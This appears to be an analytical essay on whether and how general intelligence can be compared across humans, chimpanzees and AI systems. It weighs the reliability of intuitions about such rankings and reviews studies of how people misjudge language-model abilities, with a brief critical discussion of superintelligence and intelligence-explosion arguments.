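# Judging and comparing general intelligence in very different minds

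## The claim that one mind is more generally intelligent than another

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Psychologists, biologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all use the term, but they disagree about whether it names one capacity or many. People use it to rank one another, animals and machines. These rankings matter in debates about the risks of AI, where writers often argue from the gap between people and other animals that a similar gap might one day open between AI systems and people. The minds being compared differ enormously in body, upbringing and internal design, which makes the rankings harder to justify than they seem.

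The usual starting point is the chimpanzee. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large, yet they learn a far greater variety of things, including many that none of their ancestors ever had to do. A bee builds hives by instinct and a beaver builds dams; a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the same two animals in a survey of AI ethics. Human intelligence may not be truly general, wrote Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, but it is "surely significantly more generally applicable than nonhominid intelligence". (Biologists now count chimpanzees as hominids. The passage makes *Homo sapiens* the sole exception among living things, so the older sense of the word, humans and their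 extinct relatives, must be the one intended.)

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an easier pair, people and fruit flies, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it is "easy to say" that humans are more general than fruit flies. Though they firmly believe this, they admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Their best account is that a more general mind can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They have no way of counting environments that would turn this into a definition. Others have proposed formal measures, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard any of them as settling the matter.

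### Breadth and level of skill

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. It was extraordinarily skilled at chess but had almost no breadth, meaning the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Bees are similarly narrow, since they build excellent hives but cannot build dams. An ordinary person would lose every game to Deep Blue and could not make a honeycomb from wax, but can learn to cook, drive, keep accounts and play passable chess. Calling the person more generally intelligent than Deep Blue is a claim about breadth, so losing to it at chess, however often, is not evidence against that claim.

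People have mistaken skill at one task for general intelligence before. Bostrom (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence* that in the late 1950s several experts thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was a reasonable expectation, because playing at grandmaster level seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking, all of which would be useful in other tasks. Programmers then found that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough, so a machine's skill at chess was very little evidence of broader ability.

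A mind might learn many more kinds of things than a chimpanzee can and still do most of them worse than a person, perhaps because it lacks the specialized adaptations that humans evolved for throwing stones or outwitting rivals. Nobody has yet described such an animal, but the concept of general intelligence doesn't rule one out, so "general" does not mean "human-level".

Breadth also comes in degrees. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games, but like Deep Blue, it could not fetch milk from a shop. Because breadth includes what a system can learn, a list of what it already knows may mislead. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives the example of Alice and Beth, who are new to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual errands, so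 a test made up of them would favour her, but Beth can drive anywhere and could also plan around rush-hour traffic.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Obviously more intelligent" can mean at least four things, and a speaker may slide from one to another without noticing:

- an order: people are broader than chimpanzees;
- a size: they are broader by a great deal, or by more than one person is broader than another;
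- a cause: one underlying capacity, which people have and chimpanzees lack or have less of, explains the difference;
- an extension: an AI system could stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees.

Claiming that one mind is more generally intelligent than another requires the least evidence of any comparison, because it gives only their order. When one mind can do vastly more than another, almost any sensible way of counting tasks will rank them the same way, and even critics of intelligence rankings accept some rankings of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all minds fall on a single line from less to more intelligent, and deny that every pair of minds must have an order. But they still describe chess machines and self-driving cars as narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".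 People cannot sense electric fields in water or dodge a ball while hovering, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. When two minds each succeed where the other fails, their ranking may depend on which tasks the judge counts.

Saying how much more generally intelligent one mind is than another, and not just which ranks higher, requires a unit. Machinists can say how much more precise one lathe is than another because they measure the tolerance of the parts each one makes. General intelligence has no agreed unit, and the lack of one shows in a disagreement that Yudkowsky describes in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He liked to draw a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched together near the left-hand end, the two humans almost touching. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said the drawing seemed wrong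 and that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter ranked the chimpanzee, the ordinary person and Einstein in the same order, but disagreed about the gaps between them. Scores of 1, 10 and 11 would make Yudkowsky right, while scores of 1, 2 and 11 would make Hofstadter right. Both sets of scores give the same order, so evidence about who ranks above whom could not settle the disagreement.

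Yudkowsky argued that Einstein and the village idiot are close together "in the space of brain designs", much closer than either is to a chimpanzee, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But this measures how alike two brains are, which may be a poor guide to how far apart their abilities are. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the research group AI Impacts objects that the cleverest people need not have better-designed brains and could instead have better-made copies of the same design. We could then infer little from the similarity of two brains about how hard it is to build a machine that gets from ordinary ability to genius. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the weakest human players to beating the best, so the human range was wide when measured by engineering time. However, years of engineering on one game are no more a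 unit of general intelligence than anatomy is.

A claim about the cause of a gap in intelligence needs still more support than a claim about its size, because quite different causes could have produced a gap of the same size. Bostrom plainly makes a causal claim in a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, which credits humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". His later book of the same title traces a "great leap in cognitive ability" to fairly minor changes in the brain's size and organisation, claiming both the size of the gap and its cause in one sentence.

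The best argument for a common cause is that people do so many things better than chimpanzees. Humans cannot have evolved specifically to build moon rockets, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had become better at shipbuilding, smithing and spear fighting for unrelated reasons. The common cause may be hard to see. A ship's captain and a smith both rely on the cerebellum to control movement and correct errors as they happen, but an ancient Greek would have thought their work unrelated. More knowledge of the brain might reveal more overlap of this kind.

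I think the argument is a good one, but it supports a looser conclusion than the one people often draw.

Those who favour the argument concede that they do not know whether there are two shared improvements or twenty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a unified capacity exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that evolution prepared people for particular intellectual operations and left them poor at others, and they ask why the ability to pick out objects in a cluttered room should belong with the ability to solve verbal puzzles. If Gardner is right, the human advantage consists of several separate abilities, and an engineer hoping to reproduce it would have no single capacity to increase.

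### What one person can do and what a civilisation has done

Another possible cause lies partly outside the individual brain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in metal vehicles they designed. Each engineer who worked on those vehicles built on what earlier generations had left by mining, smelting, calculating and writing things down.

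*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a rival explanation. It supposes that humans have an inborn gift for complex language that other species lack, but are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times (a figure that also has no unit). Language would let them pass on ideas and build up knowledge, which might eventually lead to spaceflight. On this view, orangutans with language could, over time, outcompete humans without it.

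Research on culture gives the idea some support. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), a population of modestly intelligent people can, over many generations, produce tools and practices that no lone genius could invent. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible after long leaching and toasting. Small amounts of the poison have no taste but do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong, so individual reasoning could make the practice worse. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* offers a similar example in Robert Burke's 1860 expedition into the Australian desert, where neither advanced equipment nor long exposure to the place made up for missing local knowledge.

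Individual ability still matters, though. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations of learners who could refine existing solutions, recombine them or do both. The method hardly mattered on easy tasks, but on hard ones the best results came from highly intelligent individuals who seldom innovated and mostly recombined what others had found. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) cites work in which cumulative culture appears only once individual problem-solving passes certain thresholds. A collective achievement such as a moon landing is therefore some evidence about individual brains, though weaker than it seems.

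Separating the two causes properly would require studying people who grew up without language but otherwise normally, and no ethical experiment could raise people that way. In the discussion under *How Smart Are Humans?*, its author mentions Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation and never acquired a first language. She had also suffered severe abuse and had almost no stimulation, so we cannot tell from her difficulties what language alone contributes. Another commenter questions whether the two causes can be separated at all, since people use language to think as well as to talk, and says it is unclear whether a monkey could do calculus if it had the words.

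### From chimpanzees to machines

The comparison between humans and apes is sometimes extended to machines, which resemble neither. In the best-known version, from the description of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. The analogy holds only if engineers can reproduce the cause of the human advantage and that advantage can extend far beyond the human level. The fact that humans have a broader range of abilities than apes doesn't establish either condition.

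The kind of advantage the machine would have also matters. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises how Bostrom distinguishes a mind that does what a human does but faster, a large collective of smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality, which could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom explains this higher quality by the difference between humans and other animals. A sceptic could accept the faster mind but doubt the higher-quality one. On this view, an advanced AI might solve in a day what takes humanity a century, but solve nothing that is permanently beyond humans, as calculus apparently is beyond chimpanzees.

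The doubt grows if language accounts for most of the human lead and a species can acquire it only once, because the same jump may then not be available again. *How Smart Are Humans?* accordingly predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". One commenter in the discussion replies that AI systems could share knowledge far better than people do, because engineers can copy a trained program exactly but cannot copy an accomplished physicist. The commenter adds that humans probably have a crude version of whatever gave them their lead, because a species with a crude version would have been the first to take off. Both replies are plausible, but the second is hard to test because there has been only one such takeoff. Direct measurements of AI systems could support a claim about their abilities, but that argument would not rely on the comparison with chimpanzees.

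### Where the claims enter arguments about AI risk

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The definition ranks the machine above any person and requires a large gap between them. Because it covers *all* intellectual activities, Good didn't have to decide how much each one counts. But his argument for the explosion relies only on skill at designing machines. A machine that was far better than people at this, and mediocre at much else, might start the same process, so the argument may need less breadth than the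 definition requires.

Bostrom's account relies more on a common measure. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which a list of separate comparisons could in principle establish. But in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he describes how a machine might reach parity with a human baseline, then with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and then go far beyond that. This description places the machine on a single scale, and the standard of comparison changes from one person to a civilisation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay by James Fodor, goes further and argues that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence.

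In the same passage, Bostrom wrote that the most advanced AI system of the day was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He hardly needed to specify a metric in 2014, because AI systems trailed people on so many kinds of task that reasonable metrics would have agreed. Such metrics agree less once a system is ahead on many tasks and behind on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. They argue that for any formula that combines such a mixture of strengths and weaknesses into one number, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Two such formulas could give dates for AI reaching parity with humans that are years apart.

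## When a sense of obviousness is evidence

People rank humans above chimpanzees in general intelligence long before they see a measure of it. Such rankings are intuitions, meaning that they seem true to people who haven't worked through reasons for them. An intuition can still be evidence, but how strong it is depends on how often false claims of the same kind would have seemed just as obvious.

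### From even odds to 61% or 95%

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that claims of this kind seem obvious 95% of the time when they are true and 60% of the time when they are false. (These figures are invented.) Of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 95 of the true and 60 of the false would seem obvious, so a claim that seems obvious has a 95 in 155 chance of being true, or about 61%. In terms of odds, seeming obvious raises the claim from 1 to 1 to about 1.58 to 1, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.60.

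If only 5% of the false claims seemed obvious, the ratio would be 19 and the probability would rise to 95%. The person might feel the same either way. To know which figure applied, they would need a record of how often such feelings had been wrong, and introspection doesn't provide one.

The absence of a sense of obviousness can be stronger evidence than its presence, especially when someone finds nearly everything obvious. With the first set of figures, 5 true claims and 40 false ones do not seem obvious, so a claim that does not seem obvious has only an 11% chance of being true.

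The starting odds also matter. If a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, even the ratio of 19 raises it only to about 16%. So "an AI system could stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees" could seem as obvious to somebody as "people are broader than chimpanzees" and still deserve less belief, because we have less other evidence for it.

### A hundred people with one source

Now suppose many people find the claim obvious. If ten people judged independently, each with the weak ratio of 1.58, we could multiply the ten ratios to get odds of about 99 to 1, or a probability of 99%. With a hundred people, the odds would be about 90 billion billion to 1.

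Independence here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one person's intuition doesn't help us predict anyone else's. If something in everyone's upbringing makes the claim seem obvious to all of them or to none, then after hearing from the first person we would expect the other ninety-nine to agree whether the claim was true or false. Each of their intuitions therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 61%. Similarly, if a hundred passengers report the same time from one station clock, their agreement is good evidence that nobody misread it, but not that the clock is right.

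Most real groups fall between these extremes, and surveys can sometimes rule out a particular shared source. Irikefe (2024), in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, describes a study by Edouard Machery and colleagues of people in 23 countries, speaking 17 languages. Participants heard about a man who rings a hospital, learns that it has a patient with his wife's name, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. She is, but in a different one. Roughly 70% to 90% of participants gave answers consistent with the view that the man did not *know* she was in hospital. No single culture can explain that much agreement, but it could still come from something all humans share, which surveying more humans could not rule out. Comparisons between people and chimpanzees have the same problem, because every judge is human.

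Repetition can also raise confidence without adding evidence. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) note that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is and much less on how good it is. Redundant, flimsy evidence therefore tends to make people overconfident, so they speak too assertively and others believe them more than they should. In this way, a community whose members keep telling one another about the gap between apes and humans could grow surer about the gap between humans and machines.

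### When experts' intuitions deserve trust

Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman, by contrast, had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. The two expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

They define skilled intuition as recognition, following Herbert Simon, who studied chess players. A cue in the situation calls up information the expert has stored in memory. This works only if the environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and if the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

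Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, the nurses identified a range of signs, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Anyone who relied on cues learned from adult patients would have misread those signs in a newborn, however good their record with adults.

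Stock picking fails on regularity because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting fails too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

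None of these people could have told by introspection how good their intuitions were. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and how they would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but the feeling remained as strong as before. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a feeling of confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, and that people deciding whether to trust a judgement should look at the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

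They add that experts are usually better at some tasks in their field than others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Forecasters and engineers, who soon learn of their mistakes, tend to know the limits of their skill and refuse questions outside their field. In other professions, feedback on long-term judgements arrives late or never, and people carry their confidence from tasks they have mastered to ones they haven't.

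### A colleague, a chimpanzee and an AI system

Within limits, judging a colleague is the best case for intuition. A manager who has watched someone write reports for two years has seen many reports succeed or fail, and next month's will probably resemble last month's. That experience is weaker evidence of whether the same person would do well in a very different job. Managers also seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so they get feedback only on the people they hired.

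People who judge other people for a living have a poor record, even though each of us has known hundreds of members of our own species. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among personnel selectors, college admissions officers and clinical psychologists. They also cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the humans did better in 8. Formulas were much better at predicting college performance and job turnover, among other outcomes.

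A few people get the right kind of practice with chimpanzees. A keeper who guesses that a particular animal will work out a latch may know by evening whether the guess was right. But most people who find humans obviously more general have never worked with a chimpanzee, and even the keeper gets feedback only on particular animals and tasks, not on which *species* is broader. So nobody can have learned to recognise general intelligence across species the way the nurses learned to recognise infection. Humans may well be more general all the same, but the evidence for this comes from ordinary facts about what people and chimpanzees learn to do, which anyone can write down and check.

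Users of AI systems get plenty of practice, and on some tasks they also get excellent feedback. A programmer can see whether a program runs, and so can soon learn which requests a given model handles well. But companies replace their models within months, and what the programmer learned may not hold for the new one. Feedback is poor on other tasks, such as summarising, because few people check a summary against the original document. A user who judges each answer by how well it reads is in something like the physician's position, because this check can confirm a false judgement.

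Cues that are reliable for people may also be unreliable for language models. A person who can explain a legal rule clearly can usually apply it to a simple case. We have to test whether a language model that explains the rule can apply it too, and the result may differ from one model to the next. As with the newborns, long success in judging one group gives no assurance about judging another.

### Cummins's dilemma

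The natural remedy is to calibrate an intuition by checking intuitions of that kind against an independent measure to learn how often they are right. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Cummins (1998) argued that this is hopeless for philosophical intuitions. Philosophers test theories against intuitions much as scientists test theories against observations, but scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo's critics asked whether his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the Moon, the proper response was to point it at something of known size and shape.

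Cummins argues that intuitions about knowledge or justice can't be tested this way. Other intuitions can't serve as the standard because they need checking too, and cases on which everyone already agrees would test nothing. The only remaining standard is a fully worked-out theory of the subject. But anyone with such a theory could use it to answer every question directly, so intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

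The same dilemma applies to general intelligence. Researchers can check our intuitive rankings of people, chimpanzees and AI systems only if they have a trusted measure that covers all three, and if they had one, they would have little use for the rankings.

Cummins's demand is too strong if it applies to every source of belief. Each source would have to be checked against another, without end, and perception would fail the test along with intuition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Irikefe gives the example of an eye test, which relies on the ophthalmologist's eyesight.

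The dilemma also assumes that a check must cover the whole subject. Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) deny this in *Intuition & Calibration*. They argue that we can check an instrument on cases where independent answers exist, then extend the result to other cases if we understand how the instrument works well enough to expect the same accuracy there. Galileo had to do this with his telescope, which he could test on towers but not on lunar mountains. Martin Horky, one of his opponents, exploited the difference.

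Weinberg and colleagues were not optimistic about philosophy as it stood. They thought we have reason to trust everyday judgements but no account of why that trust should extend to the strange cases philosophers invent, though someone might supply one. Irikefe believes that we already have one, namely that people judge philosophers' stories with the same capacities they use every day. He would trust judgements about stories whose events could easily happen given how the world is now. He counts winning a lottery as such an event, even though it is rare, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. He excludes a story in which rays from outer space give someone a brain lesion that makes them believe, correctly, that they have a brain lesion. Even for the mundane stories, he treats experimental results as decisive.

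### How near the comparisons are

Comparing people with chimpanzees or AI systems is mundane by Irikefe's test because both exist, while comparing people with a future superintelligence probably isn't. But Irikefe devised the test for stories about things like knowledge. When ranking minds, it seems to matter more whether the cues a judge has learned still correlate with ability in the new case.

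Researchers could begin with pairs they can check, asking people to predict which of two strangers will learn more of a varied set of tasks and then teaching both strangers the tasks. They could repeat this with two chimpanzees, with a chimpanzee and a child on tasks that suit both bodies, and with two AI systems. A good record on pairs of people would be only partial evidence that we can judge chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share much of our anatomy and ancestry, so some cues, such as persistence with a puzzle, may mean much the same in both species. But we can't use conversation, which is perhaps the most useful cue among people. With a language model, conversation is almost the only cue available, and the model learned it in a way no human has, so success in judging people by their talk is little evidence that we can judge the model by its talk.

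At least one extension of this kind has failed. In the late 1950s, experts expected that a machine skilled at chess would have other abilities too. One failure is too few to estimate how often such extensions are right, but it shows that informed people can get this kind of comparison badly wrong.

A rough measure can still rank two things that differ greatly. Bathroom scales that may be off by five kilograms can show that an adult weighs more than a toddler, but cannot reliably rank two adults of similar weight. Similarly, our rough sense of how broad a mind's abilities are may be good enough to rank humans above chimpanzees, but not to say how far above, or to rank a person against an AI system with a different mix of strengths.

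### In defence of what seems true

Unlike Cummins, who would distrust intuitions until someone has calibrated them, the philosopher Michael Huemer would trust them by default. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer, 2007) defends the principle that if something seems true to a person, and the person has no grounds for doubting it, then the person has at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers eyesight and memory as well as intuition. Huemer's main argument is that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. He argues that opponents reject it because it seems wrong to them, or because it seems to conflict with other things that seem right, so if seemings justify nothing, their rejection is unjustified too.

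The principle is only that a seeming gives some justification, which is compatible with 61%. Grounds for doubt also include evidence that a kind of seeming is unreliable. Huemer gives the example of snap judgements, which count for little because we know that carelessness leads to mistakes. If we found that long thought made us less accurate, he says, we ought to prefer snap judgements. So a person with no record of how often such seemings are right may start by believing what seems true, but should defer to the record as it comes in.

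The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* lists a standing objection about seemings that arise from a wish or a prejudice, which it calls tainted sources. Someone who badly wants humans to be special may find it obvious that no machine could equal them. It is hard to see why the wish should give the belief any support, yet the person may be unaware of any reason to doubt it.

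George Bealer and Laurence BonJour defend intuition differently, arguing that reasoning of any kind relies on it somewhere. On BonJour's view, even someone drawing a conclusion from premises must simply see that it follows. In Bealer and Strawson's symposium *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), Bealer directs the argument at philosophers who admit only observation as evidence. These philosophers must first use intuition to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a simple explanation. If those intuitions are unreliable, the errors spread through everything built on them. If they are reliable, Bealer argues, then so are our many intuitions that intuitions are evidence, and observation is not the only evidence.

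A version of this argument applies to replacing intuitions about intelligence with tests. A test's designer must decide that planning a route belongs in it and digesting grass does not, and no earlier test made that decision for them. Some reliance on intuition therefore seems unavoidable. That doesn't mean every intuition about intelligence deserves the same trust. Bealer defends only intuitions in which a claim seems *necessarily* true, such as the intuition that if a statement is true, so is its double negation. He calls our sense that a house will fall if someone undermines it a "physical intuition", because we can imagine the house staying up. The view that it is unwise to build on a flood plain is only common sense.

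The claim that people are more general than chimpanzees is like the house and flood plain examples in that it doesn't seem necessary, since evolution might have gone differently. BonJour also requires apparent necessity, along with reasonably careful thought beforehand. Of the three, only Huemer's principle is broad enough to cover the ranking, and it offers only provisional support. The defence of that principle also relies on intuitions about when a belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as circular, though it also expresses doubt that any basic source of belief can avoid some circularity.

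### Perhaps it was never an intuition

Herman Cappelen thinks this whole debate rests on a mistake about what philosophers do. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, he complains that almost everyone assumes philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence, but nobody has made a careful case for this claim, which he thinks needs data. He looked at how philosophers use the word "intuitive" and at well-known arguments about imaginary cases, and found no sign of the special reliance on intuitions that others describe. Critics reply that much of the language he examined plausibly refers to intuitions, and that a writer can argue for a verdict while also treating its intuitiveness as support.

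Cappelen often sees tacit knowledge where other people see intuition. You may never have asked yourself whether more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, but you know that they do. You know this from many things you have learned, though you might struggle to list them. Our comparisons of people's intelligence with that of chimpanzees may also rest on tacit knowledge. Most adults have seen humans cook, drive, read maps and mend roofs, and have some idea how chimpanzees spend their days.

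If he is right about this case, the sense of obviousness is a summary of evidence, and we can try to list that evidence. Doing so would show how much of it concerns what individual people can do and how much concerns civilisation, which an overall impression tends to blend. It would also prevent double counting, which happens when somebody lists the facts about cooking and maps and then adds, as a further reason, that the conclusion is obvious. We have no comparable experience of AI systems more capable than any that exist, so a sense of obviousness about them must come from somewhere else, such as an analogy or a trend.

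### Predictions and reports about words

The blog post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates intuitions that serve as predictions from those that express how compelling someone finds a principle. A grandmaster's feeling that White stands better is a prediction, and we trust it more than a beginner's because the grandmaster has more experience. But it would be odd to reject someone's belief in the law of non-contradiction because they had no experience of worlds where it fails. A commenter on the post proposes another kind, intuitions about what words mean. When people say that the man who rang the hospital did not "know" where his wife was, they may be reporting how they use the word, and they have some authority about that. According to the philosopher Brian Talbot, Hilary Kornblith holds a sceptical version of this view, that the intuitions in philosophy merely tell us about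 our concepts.

"People are more general than chimpanzees" seems to be partly a prediction and partly a report of how the speaker uses the word "general". One way to separate the two is to ask what would make the speaker take the claim back. Suppose researchers tested both species on many tasks new to both, and the chimpanzees learned more of them. A speaker who then gave up the claim had been making a prediction, while one who objected that these weren't the sort of tasks they meant by "general" had been at least partly reporting how they use the word.

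The report about the word is probably the more reliable of the two. Fluent English speakers are seldom wrong about whether they would call a creature that reads, cooks and builds boats more general than one that cracks nuts, so the favourable figures of 95% and 5% might be realistic for that question. But usage can vary. In 2004, Machery and colleagues asked people whom a name refers to when the story attached to it turns out to be false. 56.5% of Western participants, but only 31.5% of Chinese participants, answered in line with the theory that a name's reference depends on how it was passed down. Irikefe reports that a later team, working in Japanese, got significantly different answers when it changed the phrasing of the question. Answers to an international survey about "general intelligence" could easily differ because of how the questions were translated.

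A speaker can be right to feel certain about how to use the word "general" and then, without noticing, carry that certainty over to a prediction that uses the word. If "AI systems will be more general than people" only forecast how English speakers will one day describe machines, we could infer nothing from it about what the machines could do. An argument about risk depends on the claim that such a system would learn and solve more kinds of problem than people can, and knowing how to use the word "general" is no evidence for that.

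## Known errors in judging the abilities of other minds

Nobody can watch a mind attempt every task, so people judge its breadth from a few successes and failures. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) records how participants in a robot experiment explained such judgements. One had watched a robot move a plastic bottle and trusted it with a can because the two had similar shapes. Another had seen a robot fail to get around a stationary object and didn't expect it to follow a moving one, which seemed much harder.

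Both inferences would be sensible about a person. Someone who can lift a bottle can also lift a can, and a child who can't add won't manage long division. Human abilities are correlated in familiar ways, probably because we have similar bodies, grow up on similar schedules and usually learn simple things before complicated ones. The abilities of a system that learned from different materials, in a different order, may be correlated differently.

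### The weight of an easy mistake

People who score standardised tests use a mathematical version of the same idea. They assume that each pupil has a level of ability, each question has a level of difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that strong pupils fail an easy question 1% of the time and weak pupils 20%, while on a hard question strong pupils fail 40% of the time and weak pupils 80%. Weak pupils are then 20 times as likely as strong ones to miss the easy question, but only twice as likely to miss the hard one, so missing the easy question is much stronger evidence that a pupil is weak. Similarly, getting a hard question right is better evidence of strength than getting an easy one right.

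In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI's abilities by what is difficult for humans. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, a pattern no human test-taker showed, so failing an easy question was no stronger evidence of poor overall performance than failing a hard one.

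The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on particular questions, and another of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, confidence fell by about 6.7 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest, though its actual success rate barely changed with difficulty.

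Participants also revised their predictions after seeing ChatGPT answer one other question. Their confidence in it rose more when it answered a hard question correctly than an easy one, and fell more when it got an easy question wrong than a hard one. The effect was about half as large for mistakes as for successes.

Feedback did not always correct the error. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI system, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded. Humans were better on one set of questions (78% against 66%) and the AI system on the other (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. But when the system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every question, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a black box. Those who gave the named system every question had seen it outperform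 humans on hard questions and presumably concluded that it must be better at easy ones too.

In a field test with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux measured how people reacted to strange mistakes. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is as useless as an answer about baby food, but a person might more easily make the first mistake. They showed 905 current or expecting parents question-and-answer pairs of this kind from real conversations. Of those who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. The chatbot was highly accurate, so the strange mistakes turned people away from a good system.

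### When a better model does worse

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. People mostly kept their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds.

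Mistakes had more influence than successes. The program estimated an average 46% chance of a change of mind after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites similar findings from earlier research on automation, where users gave visible failures too much weight.

Vafa and his co-authors ran a small test, with 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, of whether people judge each other better than they judge language models. Participants did not know whether a person or a language model had given the answer they saw. Their confident predictions were right more often about people, and their more confident predictions about language models were not clearly more accurate. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*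 (2024), Rambachan attributes the difficulty of judging models to their lack of human patterns of expertise, and the article suggests that people may improve with experience.

These errors can even reverse a ranking that should be clear. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second dominates the first. But a user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and it will then fail on many single-variable problems. The same user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. Anyone who compared the two by their records in use would wrongly rank the first model higher.

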